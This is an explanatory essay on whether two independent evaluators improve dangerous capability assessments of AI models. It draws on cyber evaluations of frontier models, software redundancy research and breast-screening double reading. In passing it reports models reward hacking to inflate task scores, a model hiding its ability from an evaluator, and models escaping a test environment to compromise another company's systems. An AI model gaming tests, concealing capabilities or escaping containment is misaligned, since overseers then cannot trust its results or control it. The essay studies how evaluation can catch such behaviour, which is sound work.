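# Does requiring two independent evaluators improve dangerous capability assessments?

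## What dangerous capability assessments are and what a second evaluator could do

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, things that could cause severe harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons development. AI companies run these assessments on their most powerful models before and after release. So do outside organisations, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), security companies such as Irregular, and nonprofits such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The evaluator is whoever assesses the model, whether a company team or an outside organisation. The results inform decisions about how heavily to guard a model and whether to release it, so mistakes can have serious consequences. A second evaluator could catch some of these mistakes, but may not help if both evaluators use the same methods and overlook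 the same things, or if each puts in less effort because the other is also checking.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An assessment therefore has to specify who might do the harm and what currently stops them. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment is little help to someone with no centrifuges, but it might help a state that already runs a civilian nuclear programme quite a lot.

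### From a threat to a threshold

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, is a good case to follow because the company published most of the steps. OpenAI considered the threat of an attacker using the model to find undiscovered security flaws (zero-days) in well-protected software and build working attacks (exploits) on them. The company's concerns, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), include a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls, and a break-in at international financial systems with consequences in the billions of dollars. Few people have the skill for such work, and those who do need a lot of time, so the test has to establish whether the model removes the need for this scarce expertise.

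OpenAI's security experts therefore gave Astra the source code and a working build of a widely used browser, and told it to find unknown flaws and compromise the target. They watched the run for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from offering ideas or steering the work, because their help would have made it impossible to separate the model's skill from their own.

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a browser, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps during a test. OpenAI calls this a "harness". The scaffold here was Codex, OpenAI's standard software for coding agents, with web access, debugging tools and up to 64 helper agents.

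The score depended on whether the exploit worked. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from running commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that the build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level based on the browser exploit, a similar success against an operating system, and a set of automated benchmarks.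 This conclusion required a fair amount of judgement, since two targets are not "many" and no single score corresponds to the threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company responded by delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, adding monitoring that can halt unauthorised actions, and at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

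### Why low scores are weaker evidence than high scores

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. An elicitation failure occurs when a result understates a model's ability because the evaluator did not draw it out. The result alone does not show whether the evaluator failed to draw out the ability or the model lacks it.

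The gap can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. Another team then built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them with several.

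Refusals can hide ability too. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with an expert-derived danger threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but OpenAI trains its models to refuse such questions. When it counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That adjustment is deliberately generous, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. Still, an evaluator who reported only the 63% could have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

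An evaluator can also miss a capability by giving the model too few attempts or too little computing. In The Last Ones, a test built by AISI, a model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so an evaluator who ran the test once would have had roughly a 70% chance of recording a failure. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual measure of how much computing it has used). Until late 2025, larger token budgets rarely changed cyber results because models stalled early, but AISI and Irregular have since found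 that recent models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

Even when a model fails a test with its full budget, it may still have the skill being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the conventional IT sections, so the result showed little about its skill on the industrial sections. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

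If a model breaks into a browser during a test, it has shown that it can break into that browser, and a later failed attempt does not change that. Barnett and Thiergart write that assessments can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Irregular's tests of Astra are an example. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own experts saw two. The targets and scaffolds differed, and Irregular's sandbox had no internet access. Irregular's result does not disprove the browser exploit, but if it had been the only result, Astra might have appeared to be below the Critical level.

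All this assumes that the success is valid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Contamination, where a model already knows the answer or can look it up, can also inflate a score. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of published browser-engine flaws, but in one task it failed with the flaw supplied and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Even a valid success on a test range is not equivalent to a real attack. AISI's ranges have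 no active defenders, and the institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI conceded that it was far from eliciting everything a well-motivated actor could. For misuse by humans, though, an evaluator only needs to elicit more than the attackers can, as Barnett and Thiergart point out. That seems feasible against amateurs and much harder against a state.

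### Misses and false alarms

An evaluator can miss a danger that is present (a false negative) or raise a false alarm about one that is absent (a false positive). Elicitation failures produce misses, while reward hacking and contamination produce false alarms.

If an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, the developer releases the model without safeguards it would otherwise have built, and attackers can elicit the capability that the evaluator did not. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS treats the incident as a case of both dangerous capability and loss of control. An evaluator who underrates a model's skill will probably contain it too weakly during testing.

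A false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, but it still does some. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of defenders who look for flaws in order to fix them. If the model were not in fact dangerous, those disruptions would bring no benefit. Governments can also act on a finding. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after research on a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research did not think it was geared to offensive use. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access to Fable 5 returned after about two weeks. The dispute concerned a safeguard and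 not a capability score, but it gives some idea of the disruption that acting on a contested finding can cause.

If missing a dangerous capability could lead to catastrophe, it makes sense to accept quite a few false alarms to avoid a miss. There is presumably a limit, since people may start to discount reports after several false alarms.

### What "two evaluators" can mean

Two evaluators may separately test for the same capability, such as exploiting a hardened browser. Each runs its own tests and reaches its own answer, so the second evaluator might draw out a capability that the first failed to.

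The two evaluators may instead divide the work, so that one assesses cyberattack capabilities and the other biological ones. Each danger is still assessed only once, though perhaps by someone better qualified.

One evaluator may instead review the other's work, reading its methods, records and reasoning without necessarily running the model. This is a good way to catch a faulty scoring rule or an overconfident conclusion, but it reveals little about what the model would have done with a better scaffold, because nobody tries one.

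*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts outside assessments by three functions they serve for the developer. In supplementation, outsiders contribute expertise or capacity that the developer lacks, which corresponds to dividing the work. In robustness, outsiders apply methods of their own choosing to the same safety claims, which corresponds to separate testing. Confirmation is mostly review, in which outsiders check whether the developer's tests measure what they should or whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. The Forum also counts replication as confirmation, although replication is separate testing with the first evaluator's prompts and scoring. Replication can expose a coding error or a fluke, but if the original scaffold was too weak to bring out the capability, a faithful copy will be too weak as well.

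*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the same worry. It describes an evaluator by which inputs the evaluator can tell apart. A model that can make all of the evaluator's distinctions and some finer ones can answer as though it made only the evaluator's, and its answers will not reveal the finer ones. More elicitation does not help against a model that hides its ability this way, but an evaluator that can make finer distinctions might. A second evaluator therefore sharpens the assessment exactly when it can tell apart some pair of inputs that the first cannot. The result concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. It also leaves aside bad luck, such as the seven failed attempts in ten on The Last Ones, where even an identical second evaluator would help.

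Medicine has long used double reading for mammograms, in which two readers each examine the same breast X-ray. Auditing has also used two examiners, in joint audits, but the two firms divide most of the work of auditing one company and sign a single opinion.

For AI models, the natural comparison is whether two independent evaluators together miss fewer dangerous capabilities than one, without raising so many extra false alarms that the gain is lost. A regulator deciding whether to require a second assessment needs to know this, but the comparison overstates the benefit of adding a separate evaluator, because two evaluators usually use more resources than one and extra resources reveal more capabilities on their own. When AISI raised the limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the length of cyber tasks that the leading models can complete with 80% reliability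 rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. Similarly, suppose that each attempt at The Last Ones has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that two attempts both fail is 49%, whether two evaluators make one attempt each or one evaluator makes both.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets for much the same reason, and evaluators should be compared that way too. The stricter test is whether two evaluators are more accurate than one with the same total budget of money, staff time and computing. If they are not, a regulator could get the same benefit by giving the second evaluator's budget to the first.

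## How much a second evaluator can reduce missed dangers

Two evaluators together overlook a danger only if both miss it. How often that happens depends on how often each one misses and on whether they tend to miss the same dangers. The examples in this section use made-up rates, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, to give a rough idea of how much a second evaluator could help.

### The chance that both miss

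If two evaluators each miss a share m of real dangers, and their errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the chance that both miss a danger is m × m. Correlated errors raise that chance. The correlation coefficient ρ (rho) is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two evaluators always miss the same dangers.

To get the exact formula, score each evaluator 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. Each score has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both evaluators miss, and the average of that product equals the product of the averages, m², plus the covariance of the scores. Since the variances are equal, the covariance is ρ times the variance. So:

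chance that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose m = 0.3. One evaluator misses 30% of dangers, and two with independent errors both miss 9%. If ρ = 0.5, they both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. If ρ = 1, they both miss 30%, so the second evaluator adds nothing.

The dangers that matter here are the ones the first evaluator missed. A second evaluator that catches 70% of dangers overall would also catch 70% of these if the two evaluators' errors were independent, but only 35% if their errors were correlated with ρ = 0.5. This assumes that the second evaluator has its own budget, since splitting one budget in two would probably raise the miss rate m for both.

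### Rules for combining two reports

The same formula applies to false alarms. Suppose the chance f that an evaluator reports a danger that is absent is 5%. Two evaluators then both raise a false alarm in 0.25% of safe cases if their errors are independent, and in about 2.6% if ρ = 0.5. The overall number of false alarms depends on the rule for acting on the reports.

One rule is to act if either evaluator reports danger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes safety systems for industrial plants with two separate channels, either of which can order a shutdown. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a similar Swedish railway system, which turns its signals red if its two control programs disagree. Acting on either evaluator's report gives the fewest misses,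 but a false alarm from either one also triggers action.

The opposite rule is to act only if both evaluators report danger. This removes most false alarms, but the pair misses a danger whenever either evaluator does, so two evaluators miss more dangers than one would.

In arbitration, the result stands if the two examiners agree, and the case goes to a third examiner or a consensus meeting if they disagree. For the illustration, suppose the arbitrator is a third examiner who has the same error rates as the first two and makes errors independently of them.

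| Illustration with m = 30% and f = 5% | Dangers missed, ρ = 0 | Dangers missed, ρ = 0.5 | False alarms, ρ = 0 | False alarms, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Act if either reports danger | 9% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Act only if both report danger | 51% | 40.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 21.6% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The number of misses and false alarms also depends on how often the danger is present. Suppose it is present in 200 of 1,000 assessments. One evaluator would miss 60 dangers and raise 40 false alarms. Two independent evaluators, with a rule of acting if either reports danger, would miss 18 and raise 78. Preventing 42 misses in exchange for 38 more false alarms seems very worthwhile if a miss could lead to catastrophe. If ρ = 0.5 for both kinds of error, the second evaluator prevents 21 misses and adds 19 false alarms.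 The ratio is the same, but the second evaluator prevents half as many misses for the same fee.

Arbitration looks mediocre in the table because the arbitrator there is no more accurate than the evaluators. In practice an arbitrator may have an easier job, because an evaluator who reports that a model can break into a browser can usually hand over the exploit for the arbitrator to rerun and check for cheating. If the evaluators' errors were independent, a perfect arbitrator would cut misses to 9% and false alarms to 0.25%. It still wouldn't catch the dangers that both evaluators miss, because only disagreements go to arbitration.

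### What a clean report justifies

A clean report lowers the probability that a model is dangerous but does not bring it to zero. In the same illustration, with a 20% chance beforehand that a model has the dangerous capability, one evaluator assessing 1,000 models would give clean reports to 60 of the 200 dangerous ones and 760 of the 800 safe ones. A model with a clean report therefore has a 60 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or about 7%.

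Two independent evaluators would both clear 18 of the dangerous models and 722 of the safe ones, so a model cleared by both would have a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluators' errors were correlated at ρ = 0.5, for both missed dangers and false alarms, they would both clear 39 dangerous models and 741 safe ones, and the chance would be 5%. A regulator who treated these correlated reports as independent would underestimate the remaining risk by more than half.

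The remaining risk also depends on the starting probability. If the model had an even chance of being dangerous, that probability would fall to 24% after one clean report, 9% after two independent ones, and about 17% after two with ρ = 0.5. Even odds would be a natural starting point for a new model whose predecessor came close to a threshold, and two clean reports might not be enough to justify removing its safeguards.

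### Why separate teams miss the same dangers

One might expect evaluators who never talk to each other to make independent errors. Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the system uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, a few fairly reliable ones would make an extremely reliable system.

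Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input, call the share of those programs that fail on it θ (theta), which is in effect the difficulty of that input. If you pick two programs independently, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², and this equals the square of the average plus the variance:

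chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if their programmers worked separately and their errors on any given input are independent. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

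The effect can be far larger than that. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair of programs fails together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on about 0.0034% of inputs, roughly 110 times less often.

The same argument applies to evaluators if we replace inputs with dangers. The average of θ is then the miss rate m, and the variance of θ is the extra term ρm(1 − m). Suppose each evaluator has a 90% chance of missing each danger in the hardest quarter and a 10% chance of missing each of the rest. The average miss rate is 30%, as before, but two evaluators both miss 21% of dangers, so ρ is about 0.57. Almost all of those joint misses come from the hardest quarter. Adding a third evaluator would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 18%, whereas three evaluators with independent errors would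 all miss less than 3% of dangers.

For AI models, the hard quarter might consist of abilities that appear only with an unusual scaffold or a lot of computing. Adding more evaluators of the same kind does little to catch these. A majority vote would be even worse, because when 90% of evaluators miss a danger, a larger panel is more likely to vote the wrong way.

Littlewood and colleagues attribute a more hopeful version of the theory to Littlewood and Miller. If two teams have to use different methods, what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose again that each evaluator misses 90% of a hard quarter of the dangers and 10% of the rest, but that the hard quarters do not overlap. Together they would miss only 5% of dangers, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports real pairs of faults that never made both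 programs wrong together, because one program's fault could only turn an output into a 1 and the other's could only turn it into a 0. Arranging this on purpose is much harder, since a regulator would need to know in advance which dangers each method tends to miss.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a single shared set could have removed the faults that the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs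 and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer after rounding. The shared faults occurred at both universities, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, they gave very similar answers, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

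The extra programs were still useful. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. A second program therefore removed about 98% of the failures, provided that one correct program was enough. If the programs had failed independently, an average pair would have failed together on fewer than 1 input in a million. The ρ implied by these numbers is only about 0.02, but it multiplies the joint failures more than twentyfold because individual failures are so rare. If evaluators miss 30% of dangers, the same correlation would only raise their joint miss rate from 9% to 9.4%. The experiment is strong evidence that separation does not guarantee independence, but it provides little evidence of how large ρ is for AI evaluators.

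Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They objected that the programmers were students, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the task was small, and that the teams had not followed a disciplined development method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults, whereas a voting system can give a wrong answer when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. They also said that the critics' longer specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Researchers in a later NASA study, including one of the critics, tested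 whether programs failed independently and also rejected that hypothesis.

Bishop raises a more serious objection. The launch decision combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in one condition has no effect on the output whenever another condition is true. Inputs that expose one program's mistake therefore tend to expose the others' mistakes too, and Bishop concludes that the task may be close to a worst case. NASA's aircraft-sensor task left little room for this effect, but the programs still failed together, largely because programmers had misunderstood the same things.

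Two recent studies repeated the exercise with AI in place of the students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though most of that reduction seems to come from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times.

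Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Majority voting achieved only 43 to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where independence was most needed.

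### Estimating what both evaluators missed

If two evaluators each produce a list of findings, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many problems both missed. Biologists first used this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes its use in software, where the estimated number of remaining defects helps a team decide whether to inspect a document again.

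A single verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" gives nothing to count, so AI evaluators would need to list something like the harmful tasks that they got the model to complete. As an illustration, suppose one evaluator finds 12 such tasks and the other finds 10, with 6 tasks on both lists. The second evaluator found half of the first one's tasks. If it also found half of all the tasks there are, its 10 tasks imply a total of 20. In general:

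estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) ÷ number on both lists

Here that gives an estimated total of 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 tasks. The two lists contain 16 different tasks, so both evaluators missed an estimated 4.

This estimate assumes the second evaluator is as likely to find a task the first one missed as one the first one found. If some tasks are easy to elicit, both evaluators will find those, and the overlap will be too large. Suppose the model can complete 40 harmful tasks. Independent evaluators who found 12 and 10 of them would share about 3, and the formula would correctly give 40. If they share 6 because both found the easy ones, the estimate falls to 20. Having found 16 tasks between them, the evaluators believe they missed 4 when they missed 24.

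The error can be large even when both evaluators are fairly good. With 200 harmful tasks, a miss rate of 30% and ρ = 0.5, each evaluator finds 140 tasks, and on average both find 119 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of about 165. Together the evaluators have found 161, so the estimate is that about 4 tasks remain, when the true number is 39.

Experience with software inspections supports this. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a version that allows for correlation between inspectors. But the correlation can't be estimated from the data with only two evaluators, because there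 are three counts (tasks that only the first found, tasks that only the second found, and tasks that both found) and four unknowns: the total, each evaluator's detection rate, and ρ.

The estimate is still useful as a warning. If the two lists of 12 and 10 had only one task in common, the formula would give a total of 120, and it would be reasonable to suspect that many tasks remained undiscovered, as long as both evaluators were looking for the same kinds of task. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain, because evaluators who tend to miss the same tasks can also have a large overlap.

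## What a second reader adds in breast screening

The previous section used invented error rates. Breast screening has measured ones, because most European programmes have two readers examine every mammogram and many of the cancers both readers miss are diagnosed later. AI evaluators get much less feedback, since a capability they all miss may stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

### How double reading works and how misses come to light

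Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms, every two years in the Netherlands and Norway and every three years in England. Two readers, usually radiologists, each examine the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In blinded double reading, the second reader does not know what the first decided. Each reading takes 59 seconds on average, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

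Recalled women get further imaging and, if the result still looks suspicious, a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. These tests show whether the recall was correct or a false alarm. Misses are harder to count, because nobody takes a biopsy from a woman whom both readers cleared. Researchers have to wait for cancers that appear between a clear screening and the next one, called interval cancers, and for those that the next screening finds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 UK women. Screening found 876 cancers, another 336 appeared as interval cancers, and the next round found 789.

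Some interval cancers were missed at screening, while others only became visible afterwards. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see it on 20 to 25% of the earlier mammograms.

### What the second reader found in the Netherlands

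Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the south of the Netherlands between July 2013 and January 2015. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each mammogram, blind to each other's decisions. Each radiologist read at least 10,000 mammograms a year. There was no arbitration, so either reader could send a woman for further tests.

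The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Detection therefore rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screenings, an increase of 13%, while false alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000.

That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than 4 for each cancer the first readers found. The difference doesn't mean that the second readers were less skilled, because the count credits them only with cancers the first readers missed, and the first readers had already found most of the obvious ones. Cancer is also rare in screening, so even very careful readers raise more false alarms than true ones. In the previous section's illustration, where 20% of the assessed models were dangerous, a second evaluator added less than one false alarm for each extra dangerous model it caught.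 The Dutch ratio is probably too high for models close to a threshold.

The Dutch figures also give a rough idea of how much two readers' errors overlap. Coolen and colleagues traced 162 interval cancers, and six other cancers were found because the staff who took the X-rays had raised a concern. If all 168 count as missed by both readers, the first readers missed 250 of 866 cancers (29%), and the second readers caught 82 of those 250 (33%). That corresponds to a ρ, as used in the previous section, of about 0.54, assuming the second readers missed as many cancers overall as the first.

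But most of the interval cancers may have been invisible on the screening mammogram. If only a quarter were visible, the first readers missed about 130 that they could have seen. In that case, the second readers caught almost two thirds of them, and ρ falls to about 0.2. Neither estimate includes cancers that both readers missed and only the next screening found, which would raise ρ. I would not put much weight on either number, but it is clear that two radiologists who work separately find more cancers than one and that their errors are not fully independent.

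Coolen and colleagues caution that their first readers knew someone else would also look, and might have read differently alone. If knowing this made them a little less careful, a single reader would find more than 616 cancers, and a second reader would add fewer than 82.

The study also compares two readings with a single reading, but not with one twice as long, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from a second person or from extra time. A second reading adds little to the cost of Dutch screening. An examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than 10% of that went on the radiologists. A second assessment of an AI model would need its own staff and computing, so it would be a much larger share of the total cost.

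### How the rule for disagreements changes recalls

European guidelines suggest settling disagreements by consensus or arbitration, and programmes do this in different ways. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes 46 English centres, of which 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall, to keep recalls down. In Norway the two readers discuss the case and consult a third only if they cannot agree.

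*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women in CO-OPS, a large trial of how readers work. The women came from 33 English centres, all of which used arbitration. The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 women, and at least one reader wanted to recall 49,857. After arbitration the centres recalled 32,863, fewer than the first reader alone would have. They found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had flagged.

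| | Southern Netherlands | England |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when readers disagree | Recall | Arbitration |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Recall rate if either reader is enough | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Final recall rate | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Share of detected cancers that only the second reader flagged | 11.7% | 8.9% |

A second reader therefore raised recalls by about a fifth in the Netherlands and lowered them by about a seventh in England. In both countries the second reader wanted to recall many women whom the first had cleared, so the difference came from whether anyone looked again at the cases on which the readers disagreed.

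In the English result, two readers found more cancers with fewer recalls, but the figure of 7,055 can overstate how much better the pair did than the first reader alone. Arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers that the first reader had correctly flagged, and the figure leaves those out.

Readers may also flag more women when they know that arbitration will follow. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from two London centres. Readers flagged 6.4% of women without cancer at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and 11.2% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. After arbitration, these rates fell to 3.6% and 3.4%. A first reader in England who had to decide alone would probably recall fewer than 4.8% of women, so some of the apparent reduction in recalls may come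 from how arbitration changes the first reading.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso and colleagues, 2016), a smaller Spanish study, compared double and single reading for 28,636 women. Double reading with arbitration found 148 cancers and single reading found 137. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant, but the 8% increase is close to the English figure, and the English study had about 28 times as many women.

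### Which cancers the second reader adds

The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be smaller and slower-growing. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. In the Dutch data, 59% of the invasive cancers found by second readers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those found by first readers.

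This leads to the objection that the second reader mostly adds overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. She then has surgery and perhaps other treatment she didn't need. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports that a UK review chaired by Michael Marmot estimated that 19% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening would have caused no problem, although the review panel had little reliable data. If the share is that high overall, it could well be higher among the small, low-grade cancers that the second reader adds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues accept that the clinical importance of these cancers is still open to debate, according to Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*

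On the other hand, screening aims to find cancers while they are small, so a smaller average size would also be expected if second reading worked. Some of the added cancers were also clearly serious. Nine of the 61 invasive cancers that the Dutch second readers added were of the highest grade, about the same proportion as among the first readers' cancers. In Norway, one of the two readers gave a negative score to 697 of 3,024 screen-detected cancers, and at least 67 of those 697 were of the highest grade.

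Interval cancers, which are found through symptoms between screenings, would be better evidence than tumour size. If second readers catch cancers that would have become dangerous, fewer women should develop symptoms before their next screening. Coolen and colleagues could not check this because every woman in their study had two readings, so there was no single-reading group to compare them with. The case for double reading therefore rests mainly on extra detections, and we can't tell from these studies how many of the 82 or the 627 would have become dangerous.

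AI evaluators could face a milder form of the same problem. Both evaluators will find the most obvious capabilities, so the second evaluator's additional findings may be mostly marginal. A count of those findings would then overstate the benefit, and a count of how many changed a decision about safeguards or release would be more useful.

### What happened to women whom consensus dismissed

Arbitration can reduce false alarms only by overruling a reader, and sometimes that reader was right. Martiniussen and colleagues measured how often this happened among 487,118 women in BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, between 2006 and 2017. Two radiologists each scored every breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either led to a consensus discussion.

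The readers disagreed about 35,818 women. After consensus discussions, 8,810 of them were recalled, and 697 of those (about 8%) had cancer. The other 27,008 were not recalled, and 340 of those (1.3%) were diagnosed with cancer within about two years. The discussions were fairly good at identifying which women were more likely to have cancer, but roughly a third of the cancers were in women who were not recalled.

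Some women whom both readers had flagged were also dismissed at consensus, which brings the total dismissed to 30,242. Of these, 117 had interval cancers, or 3.9 per 1,000. Of the roughly 437,000 women whom both readers had scored as normal, 735 had interval cancers, or 1.7 per 1,000. Adjusted for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening, the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as after two normal scores. Earlier UK figures that Martiniussen and colleagues cite show a similar gap, with 6.1 to 7.7 interval cancers per 1,000 after a dismissal and 2.9 after a negative screening.

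The interval cancers in dismissed women had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes, so they were not the small, slow cancers that raise concern about overdiagnosis. Both figures were similar for interval cancers after two normal scores. Some of the cancers in dismissed women may have been unrelated to what the reader had noticed, since the researchers matched scores to women and not to particular spots. For example, a reader could have flagged a harmless shadow in one breast before a cancer appeared in the other.

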